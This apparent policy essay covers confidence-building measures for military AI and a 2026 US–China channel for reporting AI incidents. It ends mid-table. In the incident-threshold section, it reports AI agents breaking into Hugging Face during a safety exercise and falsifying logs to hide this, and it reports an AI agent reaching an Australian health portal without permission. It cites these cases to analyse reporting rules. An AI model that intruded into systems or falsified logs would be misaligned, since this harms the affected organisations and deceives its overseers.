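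The process broke down over the military sites. In April 1994 the Americans and British gave Russia a confidential account of their past weapons programmes, and Russia gave none in return. Russia's presentation that October fell well short of what the Americans and British expected. Russia also wanted visits limited to two days and to objectives agreed by both sides. No Western team entered a Russian military biological site under the agreement. The last recorded step was a letter from Russia's foreign minister in April 1996, which the United States did not answer.

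Kelly gives a Western account, but he also criticizes his own side. The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites visited and led to the dismantling of some equipment, but they didn't establish whether Russia had stopped its biological weapons work.

### How managed access works

Under managed access, visitors may check one agreed point while the host shields everything else. For example, a rival might suspect a vaccine factory of growing anthrax. The company may be willing to disprove this but want to protect its production recipe and the design of a new filter.

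1. The visitors state their question, and the host says what it needs to protect. They agree that the size of the fermentation tanks and the layout of the pipes bear on the question, and that the recipe doesn't.
2. Staff put away papers, log off computers, and cover the control panels and the new filter with sheets. They leave the tanks, pipes and safety equipment in view.
3. The team follows an agreed route from the seed cultures to the filling hall. It may also choose any three of the ten side rooms on the day. If one room hides banned work, the team has a 30% chance of choosing it. If two do, its chance of finding at least one is about 53%.
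4. The visitors swab a tank. The two sides run a test on the spot that shows only whether anthrax is present, and then destroy the sample, so nobody can take the company's vaccine strain home.
5. The team asks to enter a locked room, and the host refuses. The visitors want to know whether it contains another large tank, so the host lets them measure the doorway, trace the pipes from outside and read the water meter. If that isn't enough, one inspector may look in from the door.

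The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows measures much like these. A host may cover equipment and restrict how inspectors analyse samples, but if it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way. According to an assessment published by the Acronym Institute, inspectors in the early inspections checked compliance while protecting military and business secrets.

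The method has limits in biology, because a clean swab may only mean that staff disinfected the tank the day before, and the same tank can switch from making a vaccine to making a weapon from one month to the next. In Russia, Kelly found that restrictions worked only when the host cooperated in other ways. The visitors judged each closed door together with the explanation for it, and after the story about grinding salt they had little reason to believe later explanations.

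### When a visit becomes an accusation

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments could both gain from an accurate measurement, because a government that kept to the limit wanted others to know it. At Obolensk, answering the visitors honestly would have meant admitting a violation, and Russian officials obstructed them while claiming to cooperate. Covers and agreed routes can protect a secret that is separate from the visitors' question, such as the design of a filter or a warhead, but they can't help a host that is hiding what the visitors came to check.

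Both the 1988 nuclear measurements and the biological visits were reciprocal, so reciprocity doesn't explain the difference between them. In the nuclear case, each country measured the same quantity by the same methods. In the biological visits, Moscow used its turn partly to make counter-charges, pointing to old American equipment at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. Kelly thinks this drew attention away from Russia but admits that the process might not have continued without return visits. A government could keep the benefit of return visits by requiring each side to give specific grounds for its choice of site.

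The way visitors recorded their findings also mattered. In 1988 both teams had readings from the same explosions, so they could discuss any disagreement over the numbers. The American and British biological teams reported only to their own governments, and their reports remain secret, so the hosts never had to answer written findings and outsiders still can't judge them. A short joint record of what the visitors asked, saw and couldn't see would have given both sides something to refer to without publishing the company's secrets.

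Such a record probably wouldn't have saved the American–Chinese exchange. Scientists on both sides thought the visits had gone well, and the accusation came later, from politicians who hadn't taken part. Hecker had complained that American officials controlled the programme so tightly that he lost touch with the Chinese weapons designers, but those controls didn't persuade Congress that the programme was safe. Legislators who first hear of a laboratory visit during a spy scandal have little reason to trust the people who arranged it. A government that plans such visits, including any to AI developers, would do better to tell legislators beforehand what it will show, what it expects to learn and what it is prepared to let the rival learn.

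## Proposals and declarations on military AI since 2020

CNAS's 2021 report was the most detailed early attempt to adapt Cold War measures to military AI. In it, Horowitz and Scharre listed thirteen possible measures for study, described the drawbacks of most, and recommended none. Since then, other researchers have adapted parts of the Vienna Document for AI, UNIDIR has surveyed government delegates on what they would accept, and dozens of states have endorsed declarations of principle. As far as anyone outside government can tell, these efforts have led rival states to tell each other almost nothing specific about their systems.

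### Rules for autonomous craft

Drones caused international incidents before they had much autonomy. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, and Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in June 2019.

CNAS suggests an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for autonomous craft, based partly on a 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement. It also draws on maritime prize law, which European states developed over several centuries for warships and privateers that were out of touch with their governments. Prize law set out which ships captains could attack, how they had to mark their own, when they could seize cargo and what they owed a captured crew. The new agreement would set similar rules for how autonomous craft behave near other forces. States could also tell each other when they planned to send such craft into disputed areas, and keep a hotline for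 incidents.

Outsiders could check compliance with such rules, which is rarely possible with AI. A rival can't read a drone boat's code, but it can see whether the boat keeps the agreed distance from a warship. Following the rule reveals almost nothing about how the boat navigates.

CNAS thinks the best rules would be self-enforcing, because a state that broke them would hurt itself. One candidate is a declaration that a state's autonomous craft will never fire first but will fire back. If every state adopted it, none would have a reason to start shooting. However, this depends on the craft recognising attacks correctly. If a craft mistakes a flare for a missile, it shoots first while its owner believes it shot second. To use invented figures, if craft from two navies met 5,000 times a year and misread one encounter in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistaken shot in a year would be about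 39%. Requiring craft to retreat when they detect a threat would be safer, but navies would worry that rivals could chase their craft off at will.

Rules also fail when they make a weapon useless. In the First World War, submarines could follow prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare. An incidents agreement therefore has a better chance in peacetime, when a navy loses little by keeping its distance. Even then it may fail, since similar American–Chinese rules for crewed ships and aircraft have a mixed record.

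### Marked craft, closed areas and nuclear weapons

A state could also mark its autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal, so that others know no human is making decisions on board. Pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show an opponent their missiles. That signal is credible because the opponent can see the missiles, but markings are easy to fake. A navy might mark a crewed vessel as autonomous to make others keep away, or leave an autonomous one unmarked so that an enemy hesitates to sink it.

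Even honest markings can mislead, because many systems switch between modes. CNAS notes that operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated equipment, and a foreign captain would find it even harder to know what "autonomous" meant on a given day. An instruction to other crews, such as "keep 500 metres clear", would be a more useful marking than a description of the software.

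States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or the flight path of civilian airliners. If the ban covers all uncrewed craft, anyone with radar can see a violation. Such bans are politically difficult because the most dangerous areas are usually disputed, and a state that withdraws its drones may seem to weaken its claim. CNAS expects them to work best where rivals already agree that an area is in dispute and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

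The two nuclear proposals on the list are closer to arms control. Under the first, states would promise that a human makes every decision to launch nuclear weapons, a principle American and Chinese leaders have since endorsed. Under the second, they would promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines that are meant to return. CNAS argues that cheating on the launch promise would do little harm, since most states would sign only if they already planned to keep humans in control. This also limits how much reassurance the promise gives. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to want automatic retaliation, as the Soviet Union did when it built the partly automated Perimeter system. Such a government might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat.

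### Adapting the Vienna Document

Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, starts from weapons that states already declare to each other, such as tanks and combat aircraft. If a state sends a drone with autonomous navigation to watch its border, he argues, the neighbour may care more about why it is there than about how well the software works. Questions about purpose are also easier to answer without giving away secrets. He adapts four existing practices:

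- **Defence planning:** States would add military AI to the information they exchange on doctrine, budgets and research, and discuss it at the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine.
- **Hazardous incidents:** A state whose AI system caused an incident would explain what happened through a named contact point, and any affected state could ask for details.
- **Incident records:** States would share the location of each incident, the type of equipment and what went wrong, possibly over the network that already carries Vienna Document messages.
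- **Demonstrations:** States must already show each other new types of major weapons. They would now also show what the AI does, for example how an armoured vehicle plans its route.

The incident procedure looks the most useful. A government whose drone has strayed across a border wants its neighbour to know quickly that nobody ordered the crossing, and India's delay in reporting its stray missile in 2022 shows why a duty to report would help. In a 2022 framing paper for UNIDIR, Puscas notes that the same kind of failure can matter much more in one setting than in another. A planning tool that sends fuel to the wrong depot need not worry anyone abroad, but a drone that enters a neighbour's airspace during a crisis might. A duty to report could therefore cover only failures that other states might notice and misread.

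The neighbour may still not believe the explanation, because a government that sent the drone on purpose would also blame the navigation software. The neighbour would have more reason to believe it if the drone's owner took a visible step that limited its own forces, such as grounding all drones of that type until it found the fault.

The other three practices offer less. Armies buy AI as part of vehicles, networks and office software, so a budget figure for "military AI" would depend heavily on what each state counted. A demonstration shows only what the host chooses. Miotto suggests that states might want to show off an advance to adversaries, but this may be meant to deter them as much as to reassure them. Incident records would be more informative, but also more useful to an enemy.

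He leaves out observation of exercises because he considers it too intrusive, and he doubts that states will publish system cards, which describe what an AI model can do and where it fails. Research on cyber measures similarly suggests that rivals may exchange doctrines and organisation charts, but only friendly states are likely to let each other watch their exercises.

### A notice for 2,000 drones

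None of Miotto's recommendations covers advance notice of exercises, where drones create a gap. If 1,500 personnel and 2,000 autonomous drones trained for ten days, 60 kilometres from a border, the host state would not have to notify its neighbours, because the Vienna Document's lowest troop threshold for ordinary exercises is 9,000 and none of its thresholds counts drones.

Negotiators who wanted to close this gap would first have to decide what to count. Outsiders can't see whether a drone is autonomous, so it would be easier to count every uncrewed aircraft, whoever or whatever is flying it. The total number would be a poor guide, because perhaps 1,900 of the 2,000 drones are small, hand-launched infantry models that fly no more than 10 kilometres and can't reach the border. The other 100 can fly 300 kilometres. A rule requiring notice of any exercise with 50 or more drones able to fly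 at least 100 kilometres would cover this exercise and leave out an infantry company practising with quadcopters. The rule would also have to add together all launches in the same area within, say, 30 days, so that a host couldn't hold three exercises with 40 long-range drones each and announce none of them.

The notice could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Does it reassure? | Does it reveal capability? |
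|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and dates | Defence of a river crossing, 1–10 September; long-range drones back at their depots by 13 September | Yes; neighbours can look for the return | Little |
| Area | 40 km by 30 km; no flights within 40 km of the border | Yes; radar can track the larger drones | Little |
| Forces | 1,500 personnel under one brigade; 2,000 drones, 100 of them long-range | Yes, if the numbers look plausible | Some; it suggests the size of the fleet |
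| Weapons | No live munitions | Somewhat; hard to check from outside | Little |
| Human authorisation | An officer approves each simulated strike | Slightly; nobody outside can check | Little |
| Loss of radio contact | Drones land inside the exercise area within 15 minutes | Yes; it shows which flights are abnormal | Yes; it tells an enemy what jamming does |
| Contact | A duty officer who answers within 30 minutes, day or night | Yes; neighbours can test the line | None |

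The host would leave out radio frequencies, sensor performance, known software faults and the number of drones one operator can direct. A neighbour doesn't need any of these to judge whether an attack is coming, but they would help it defeat the drones.

The entry on lost radio contact is the hardest to settle. If a long-range drone flies towards the border on the fourth day, the neighbour can see from the notice that it should have landed, and can ring the duty officer. One stray drone looks like a fault if the other 99 stay in the area, unlike 40 crossing together. But an enemy can also learn from the entry that jamming brings the drones down in a known place. The host could reduce this risk by programming a rule for the exercise alone and stating that it will not apply in wartime.

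An attacker could send an identical notice, and a neighbour couldn't tell the difference at least until the drones left the stated flight area. The neighbour can draw reassurance mainly from entries it can check against events, such as the flight area and the date of return. The line about the officer who approves each strike is among the weakest, although it sounds the most reassuring to anyone worried about autonomous weapons. An observer can't tell from a drone's flight whether a human approved its target.

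### Declaring how weapons are tested

A state can say how it tests its weapons without saying how well they did. Such a declaration could include:

- **The weapon-review procedure:** who decides whether a new weapon is lawful, at what stage, and who can stop it
- **The test standard:** the conditions a system must face, such as jamming, bad weather and unfamiliar terrain, and the changes that require a new test
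- **The rules on human authorisation:** which officers may approve the use of force, and what a system must do if it can't reach one

The scores, the conditions in which the system failed and the scenarios used would stay secret.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, though they don't have to publish their findings. The United States isn't a party, but it also reviews its weapons. CNAS notes that the United States urges other states to hold strict reviews while keeping its own private, and suggests that it do the same with AI tests.

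The simplest objection to published standards is that a government can ignore its own. CNAS replies that published rules still help ministry officials, who can cite them when a commander wants to skip a test. Statements also carry more weight when a state spends money on test centres and staff. Outsiders can do a little to check whether a state follows its standard. For example, if a navy's standard requires sea trials after each major software change to its drone boats, satellite images should sometimes show the boats at the test range.

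The line on retesting is probably the most valuable, because it stays relevant after each software update. But Miotto points to doubts about whether any test can show that a military AI system will behave as its designers intended. If these doubts are justified, a state could follow its published standard and still field an unreliable system, and its rivals would be more reassured than they should be.

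CNAS's main worry about the measure is that a rival that learned to test its AI properly would have better weapons as well as fewer accidents. Which effect matters more depends on the system. In peacetime a state probably gains if its rival's missile-warning software gives fewer false alarms, since a false alarm could start a war that neither wants. It gains much less from improvements to a rival's targeting software, which the rival would use against it in a war. This is a reason to publish the steps and responsibilities involved in testing while keeping the technical methods secret.

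The same worry applies to joint civilian research on AI safety, which CNAS compares to the American–Soviet space mission of 1975. Apollo and Soyuz could dock without either country helping the other build better missiles, but a method that makes a civilian AI model more reliable may work just as well in a weapon.

### What government delegates said they would accept

Before its May 2024 workshop, UNIDIR sorted existing measures from other fields into three types. Transparency measures include exchanges of information, notifications and visits. Cooperation measures include contact points, consultations and help for states with less expertise. Constraint measures are promises not to do something, such as hold exercises above a certain size. Puscas then drew up ten suggestions for AI, some with two versions, and asked the delegates to score each from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and again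 for likely impact, with 3 meaning "moderate" and 4 meaning "high".

| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles or limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
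| Publish how legal reviews of weapons work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates came from all the UN's regional groups, but Puscas doesn't give their number or name their countries, and she warns that a larger group might have answered differently. Most of the averages are close together. If 20 delegates had answered, two of them each scoring one point higher would raise an average by 0.1, so the gap between 3.4 and 3.5 means very little.

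The delegates found a national strategy, which a government writes alone and can fill with general principles, much more acceptable than a new UN group. Puscas suggests that small delegations may lack the staff for another set of meetings. Delegates gave the highest impact score to agreed principles or limits for particular high-risk uses, but rated these lower for acceptability, perhaps because agreeing to them would involve a political commitment. Military talks, which commit participants only to talking, scored well on both impact and acceptability.

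On testing, delegates scored sharing good practice at 3.5 and paying to train other countries' reviewers at 3.3, but publishing even general information about legal reviews at only 3.0. They seem to have been happier to teach others how to review weapons than to describe how their own governments do it. The support for sharing good practice is also less encouraging than it looks, because a state can share "good practice" without revealing whether it follows that practice itself.

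Puscas reproduces a useful check that UN experts devised for outer space in 2013, which asks who should carry out each measure and who could confirm that it had been done. For most of the suggestions for AI, the first question has a clear answer and the second has none. For example, a rival can read a national strategy but can't confirm that the army follows it.

### Borrowing from the EU's AI Act

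The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts systems used only for military purposes, but *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) argues that negotiators could still learn from how the EU wrote it. Her most useful suggestion is to sort uses of AI by risk, as the Act does, before discussing rules for them. States might agree to forbid a few uses, attach conditions to others and leave the rest unregulated. They already nearly agree that AI in nuclear command needs strict rules, and a shared list of risks might reveal other points of agreement. Sorting by use would also narrow the dispute over how to define AI, since a rule about software that recommends targets doesn't require a general definition.

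Romansky also wants companies involved in a structured way, because they build much of the technology that armies buy. The Act sets separate duties for a system's developers, sellers and users. Military rules could build on these duties, so that diplomats could concentrate on what commanders must do. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body, grew out of the REAIM summits on military AI. Romansky points out that it had 18 commissioners and about 40 experts but no industry members. A separate group set up by UNIDIR and Microsoft included people from governments, companies and universities.

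Finally, she proposes an international body that would collect expertise and encourage common standards. It might later arrange outside audits, but it would have little power to punish anyone. She thinks UNIDIR could help set it up.

The comparison has a weakness, because EU members share courts and regulators, and a company that breaks the AI Act can be fined. Rival militaries have nothing similar and would be judging each other's most secret equipment. Romansky accepts that national security limits cooperation between rivals, but argues that they can exchange information without verification if they concentrate on behaviour and communication. This is plausible for hotlines and incident reports, which a state can compare with what it sees, but less so for claims about what a system can do, as the unchecked forms submitted under the Biological Weapons Convention showed.

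### Who endorsed what

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where the United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse the declaration agree to review the legality of their systems, test them throughout their use and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The Pentagon had adopted similar principles in 2020. Endorsing states also promise to release appropriate information about how they do this, but the declaration sets no format or deadline.

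South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024. Late that year, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain. Spain hosted the third summit in February 2026. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from Romansky.

| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | 57 states | Yes | Yes | No |
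| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | 64 states | Yes | No | No |
| Resolution 79/239, committee vote, 2024 | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining | For | For | Against |
| REAIM outcome document, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No | No |

The United States gave up little by endorsing the declaration, since it had written the text and already had similar rules. But in September 2025 the Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. That position may help explain why the United States did not endorse the A Coruña text, although it was voluntary and created no body with such powers.

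China supported the general call in The Hague but not the more detailed blueprint in Seoul, and it gave no specific public reason. Its reasons for avoiding the declaration drafted by the United States are easier to infer, since mainly American allies and partners endorsed it. China's vote for the UN resolution suggests that it cares about the forum as well as the content, since every member state can take part in negotiations at the UN.

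Russia was not invited to the summit in The Hague, a year after it invaded Ukraine. In the UN committee, only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution. Russian diplomats prefer to discuss the subject in the Geneva group on lethal autonomous weapons, which works by consensus and so gives Russia a veto. They don't reject confidence-building measures altogether. Puscas cites a 2022 Russian paper that gave such measures a role in regional and global security.

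Some states are wary for the opposite reason, fearing that voluntary measures will replace a treaty. In 2023 and 2024, regional meetings in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Pakistan has argued that confidence-building measures make sense only as a complement to such rules. Britain has replied that states would need the measures even with a treaty.

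The fall from 64 endorsers in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña has at least two plausible causes. The newer text was more detailed on matters such as oversight, testing and information sharing, which may have deterred some states. That would fit UNIDIR's survey, in which delegates saw agreed limits on high-risk uses as effective but harder to accept. Relations between the United States and its European allies were also tense in early 2026, and some governments may have hesitated to sign a document that the United States had not signed. The totals don't show how much each cause contributed, and the A Coruña count may still rise because states sometimes endorse such texts months after a summit.

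### What states have exchanged

Governments have so far exchanged opinions on military AI much more than information about their systems. States that endorsed the Political Declaration held their first full meeting in March 2024. In resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he published in 2025. A follow-up resolution, 80/58, provided for further exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

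Romansky counts such meetings as a confidence-building measure in themselves, because they show that states take the problem seriously and because they give states a common vocabulary. That vocabulary would help in a crisis, when two governments may have only minutes to agree on what "human control" of a drone means. But delegates who hear a rival's views on responsible AI don't learn its operational plans, such as where its drones will fly next month.

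None of these texts is publicly known to have led a government to notify a rival of an exercise with autonomous systems, send it a test procedure or report an AI failure to it. Militaries may have done so in private, though a government that wanted credit for openness would have had reason to mention it. Some states publish their own rules. The Pentagon released an updated directive on autonomy in weapons, including requirements for testing and senior review, in January 2023, but that was a month before the United States announced the declaration.

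The endorsers could turn their promise to release information into a regular exchange by agreeing on a short standard form and a date each year to share it. They could start with the procedures for testing and legal review that they have already committed to follow. China and Russia would have no duty to take part, so the first exchanges would mostly be between countries that don't expect to fight each other.

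## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. No government is publicly known to have reported an AI failure to a rival under the declarations on military AI, so a working channel would be new. By the end of November the two governments had published no rules for it.

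In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. It would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. Its value therefore depends on whether officials send messages promptly and whether the other side believes them.

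### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. The first round was in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

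Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese delegation might therefore have struggled to answer technical questions, such as how Chinese laboratories contain a model under test. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised forum for managing risks.

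In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks had no second round. The American side of the channel ended with the change of administration in January 2025, and the two governments then held no official talks on AI until September 2026.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart intergovernmental talks on AI, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). This time trade officials led them. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". On 28 September, China's Commerce Ministry said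 that the AI dialogue came under the existing trade consultations and that Bessent and He had already held its first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing models. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were due to discuss the channel's details that day, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026), but neither government has published any. Their next meeting should be at the G20 summit near Miami, which TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) dates to 14–15 December.

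### What each government published

The two governments issued separate texts in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they differ mainly in what they call the technology. Since then, the Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI. The accounts of the Shenzhen summit differ much more than the September texts do.

| | American account | Chinese account |
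|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel (September) | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent on television | AI "always remains under human control" |
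| Military decisions (November) | As above | No mention |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text uses AI throughout. The difference mostly reflects the name Trump prefers. Still, an alert headed "SI incident" could alarm a duty officer who takes the term in its older sense of a machine far more capable than any human.

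More importantly, neither text defines an incident or names an office to receive the alerts. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) contains one sentence about the channel.

At the same summit, the two countries promised to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Nobody has explained which incidents would fall under the memorandum and which under the AI channel. If an autonomous Chinese vessel rammed an American ship, the navies might treat it as a military matter while the AI officials waited to hear what had gone wrong with the software. A simple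 rule would be to send the first notice of an incident through both the military and AI channels.

### An understanding that exists only in speech

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day. But VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention military decisions.

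Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it fits his general position, but it is unclear exactly what he agreed to. Later in the same interview, Bessent described the agreement more narrowly, saying both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being ...". A ship whose defences fire automatically at incoming missiles would violate the first version but comply with the second. So would a drone swarm that picks its own targets after an officer has approved the mission. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

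Both armed forces are also moving toward greater use of AI, which makes the question urgent. Frudd notes that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions stay with humans. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrow and unverifiable, but it was in writing. A general or diplomat invoking the Shenzhen understanding in a crisis could cite only a television interview.

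### How a government finds out

A government can't notify another about an AI incident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

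Some reporting duties already exist, though lawmakers did not write them for this purpose. California's law on frontier models, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident covers mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an AI agent quietly entering a foreign database might not count. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule is aimed at organisations whose own networks suffer damage rather than developers whose agents break into someone else's. Neither country's rules provide for passing the report to a rival government.

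Open-weight models make AI incidents harder to trace and stop. An American company that runs its own model can look up what an agent did and switch it off. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. If a criminal in a third country uses one to attack an American hospital, the model's Chinese developer has no records to report and no way to switch it off. The Chinese government could truthfully say that it doesn't know who was responsible, and the US government might not believe it.

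In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes a related difficulty as an "expertise-authority gap". According to Xiao, companies, universities and safety specialists hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. The official who answers an urgent call may have to contact an engineer to understand the message.

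### Which incidents would count

Experts have suggested quite different triggers for an alert. Triolo would probably include any autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects both sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She wants both leaders to be told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. Xiao's list is the longest, and adds unexpected behaviour by frontier models and notices of vulnerabilities in AI systems.

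Whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face incident depends on which trigger is chosen. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger, read literally, would have required notification, even though an American company's agents had attacked an American platform. Chan's probably would not have, unless the damage had been severe. Xiao would have wanted the incident reported as unexpected model behaviour. She also points out that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the attack.

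A low threshold for reporting would keep the line in regular use. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI agents from the two countries enter each other's systems without permission 200 times a year, and that five of these intrusions do serious harm. Reporting every intrusion would mean about four messages a week, while reporting only the harmful ones would mean one every ten weeks. Those reports could also come late, because harm often isn't visible on the first day. As with earlier hotlines, staff who rarely use the line will be slower when they need it. Governments could send urgent alerts for any incident involving hospitals, power supplies or military systems, and report the rest in a monthly list. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, has called for agreed classes of incident, designated contacts and emergency procedures in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert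 system for AI safety*.

Unofficial talks have already begun to define terms. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of a dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The dialogue has also produced three reports on terminology that officials could draw on. In July, before the official talks began, Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. But agreement among scholars doesn't commit anyone to use the terms. The hard part is getting a ministry to accept that a particular event at a company in its own country meets the definition.

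### When the clock starts and what the message contains

A deadline also needs a starting point. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule requiring an alert within 24 hours of the attack would have been impossible to keep. If the 24 hours had started with OpenAI's finding, the alert would have been due by 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

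The victim knew something was wrong four days before the developer did, so the channel should carry questions as well as alerts. A government whose hospital or ministry has suffered a strange intrusion could ask whether any company on the other side has lost control of an AI agent, and the other government could ask its developers. A company that was asked would know where to look in its records.

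A first message can be short. If an American agent got into a Chinese hospital system, Washington might write:

> This is an urgent first notice. At 09:10 UTC today an AI agent under test at a company in our country entered the booking system of a hospital group in your country without permission. The company stopped the agent at 11:40. No government office directed it. We do not yet know whether it changed any records. Please ask the hospitals to check today's bookings and keep their logs. We will write again within 24 hours.

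The hospitals can check when the activity started and whether it stopped at 11:40. If the rest of the message matches their own logs, they have more reason to believe that no government office was behind the activity, which they can't check themselves. The notice leaves out the model's name, how it got in, and why the company's controls failed. The hospitals' technicians may need to know how it got in to fix the vulnerability, and the company could tell them privately.

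Somebody also has to write and read these messages. Triolo expects dedicated technical staff to do this, either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later. Contact points would be quick to set up, but they would not by themselves oblige anyone to send a message.

### What the rules would have changed in the Medicare case

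An OpenAI agent reached a government portal connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. VOA reports that Australia described the event as a breach of a government health data portal. Australia has no part in the US–China channel and, as a close American ally, has many other ways to talk to Washington, but the case shows the purpose of each rule that the channel lacks.

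| Rule | Exists between the US and China? | Effect in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
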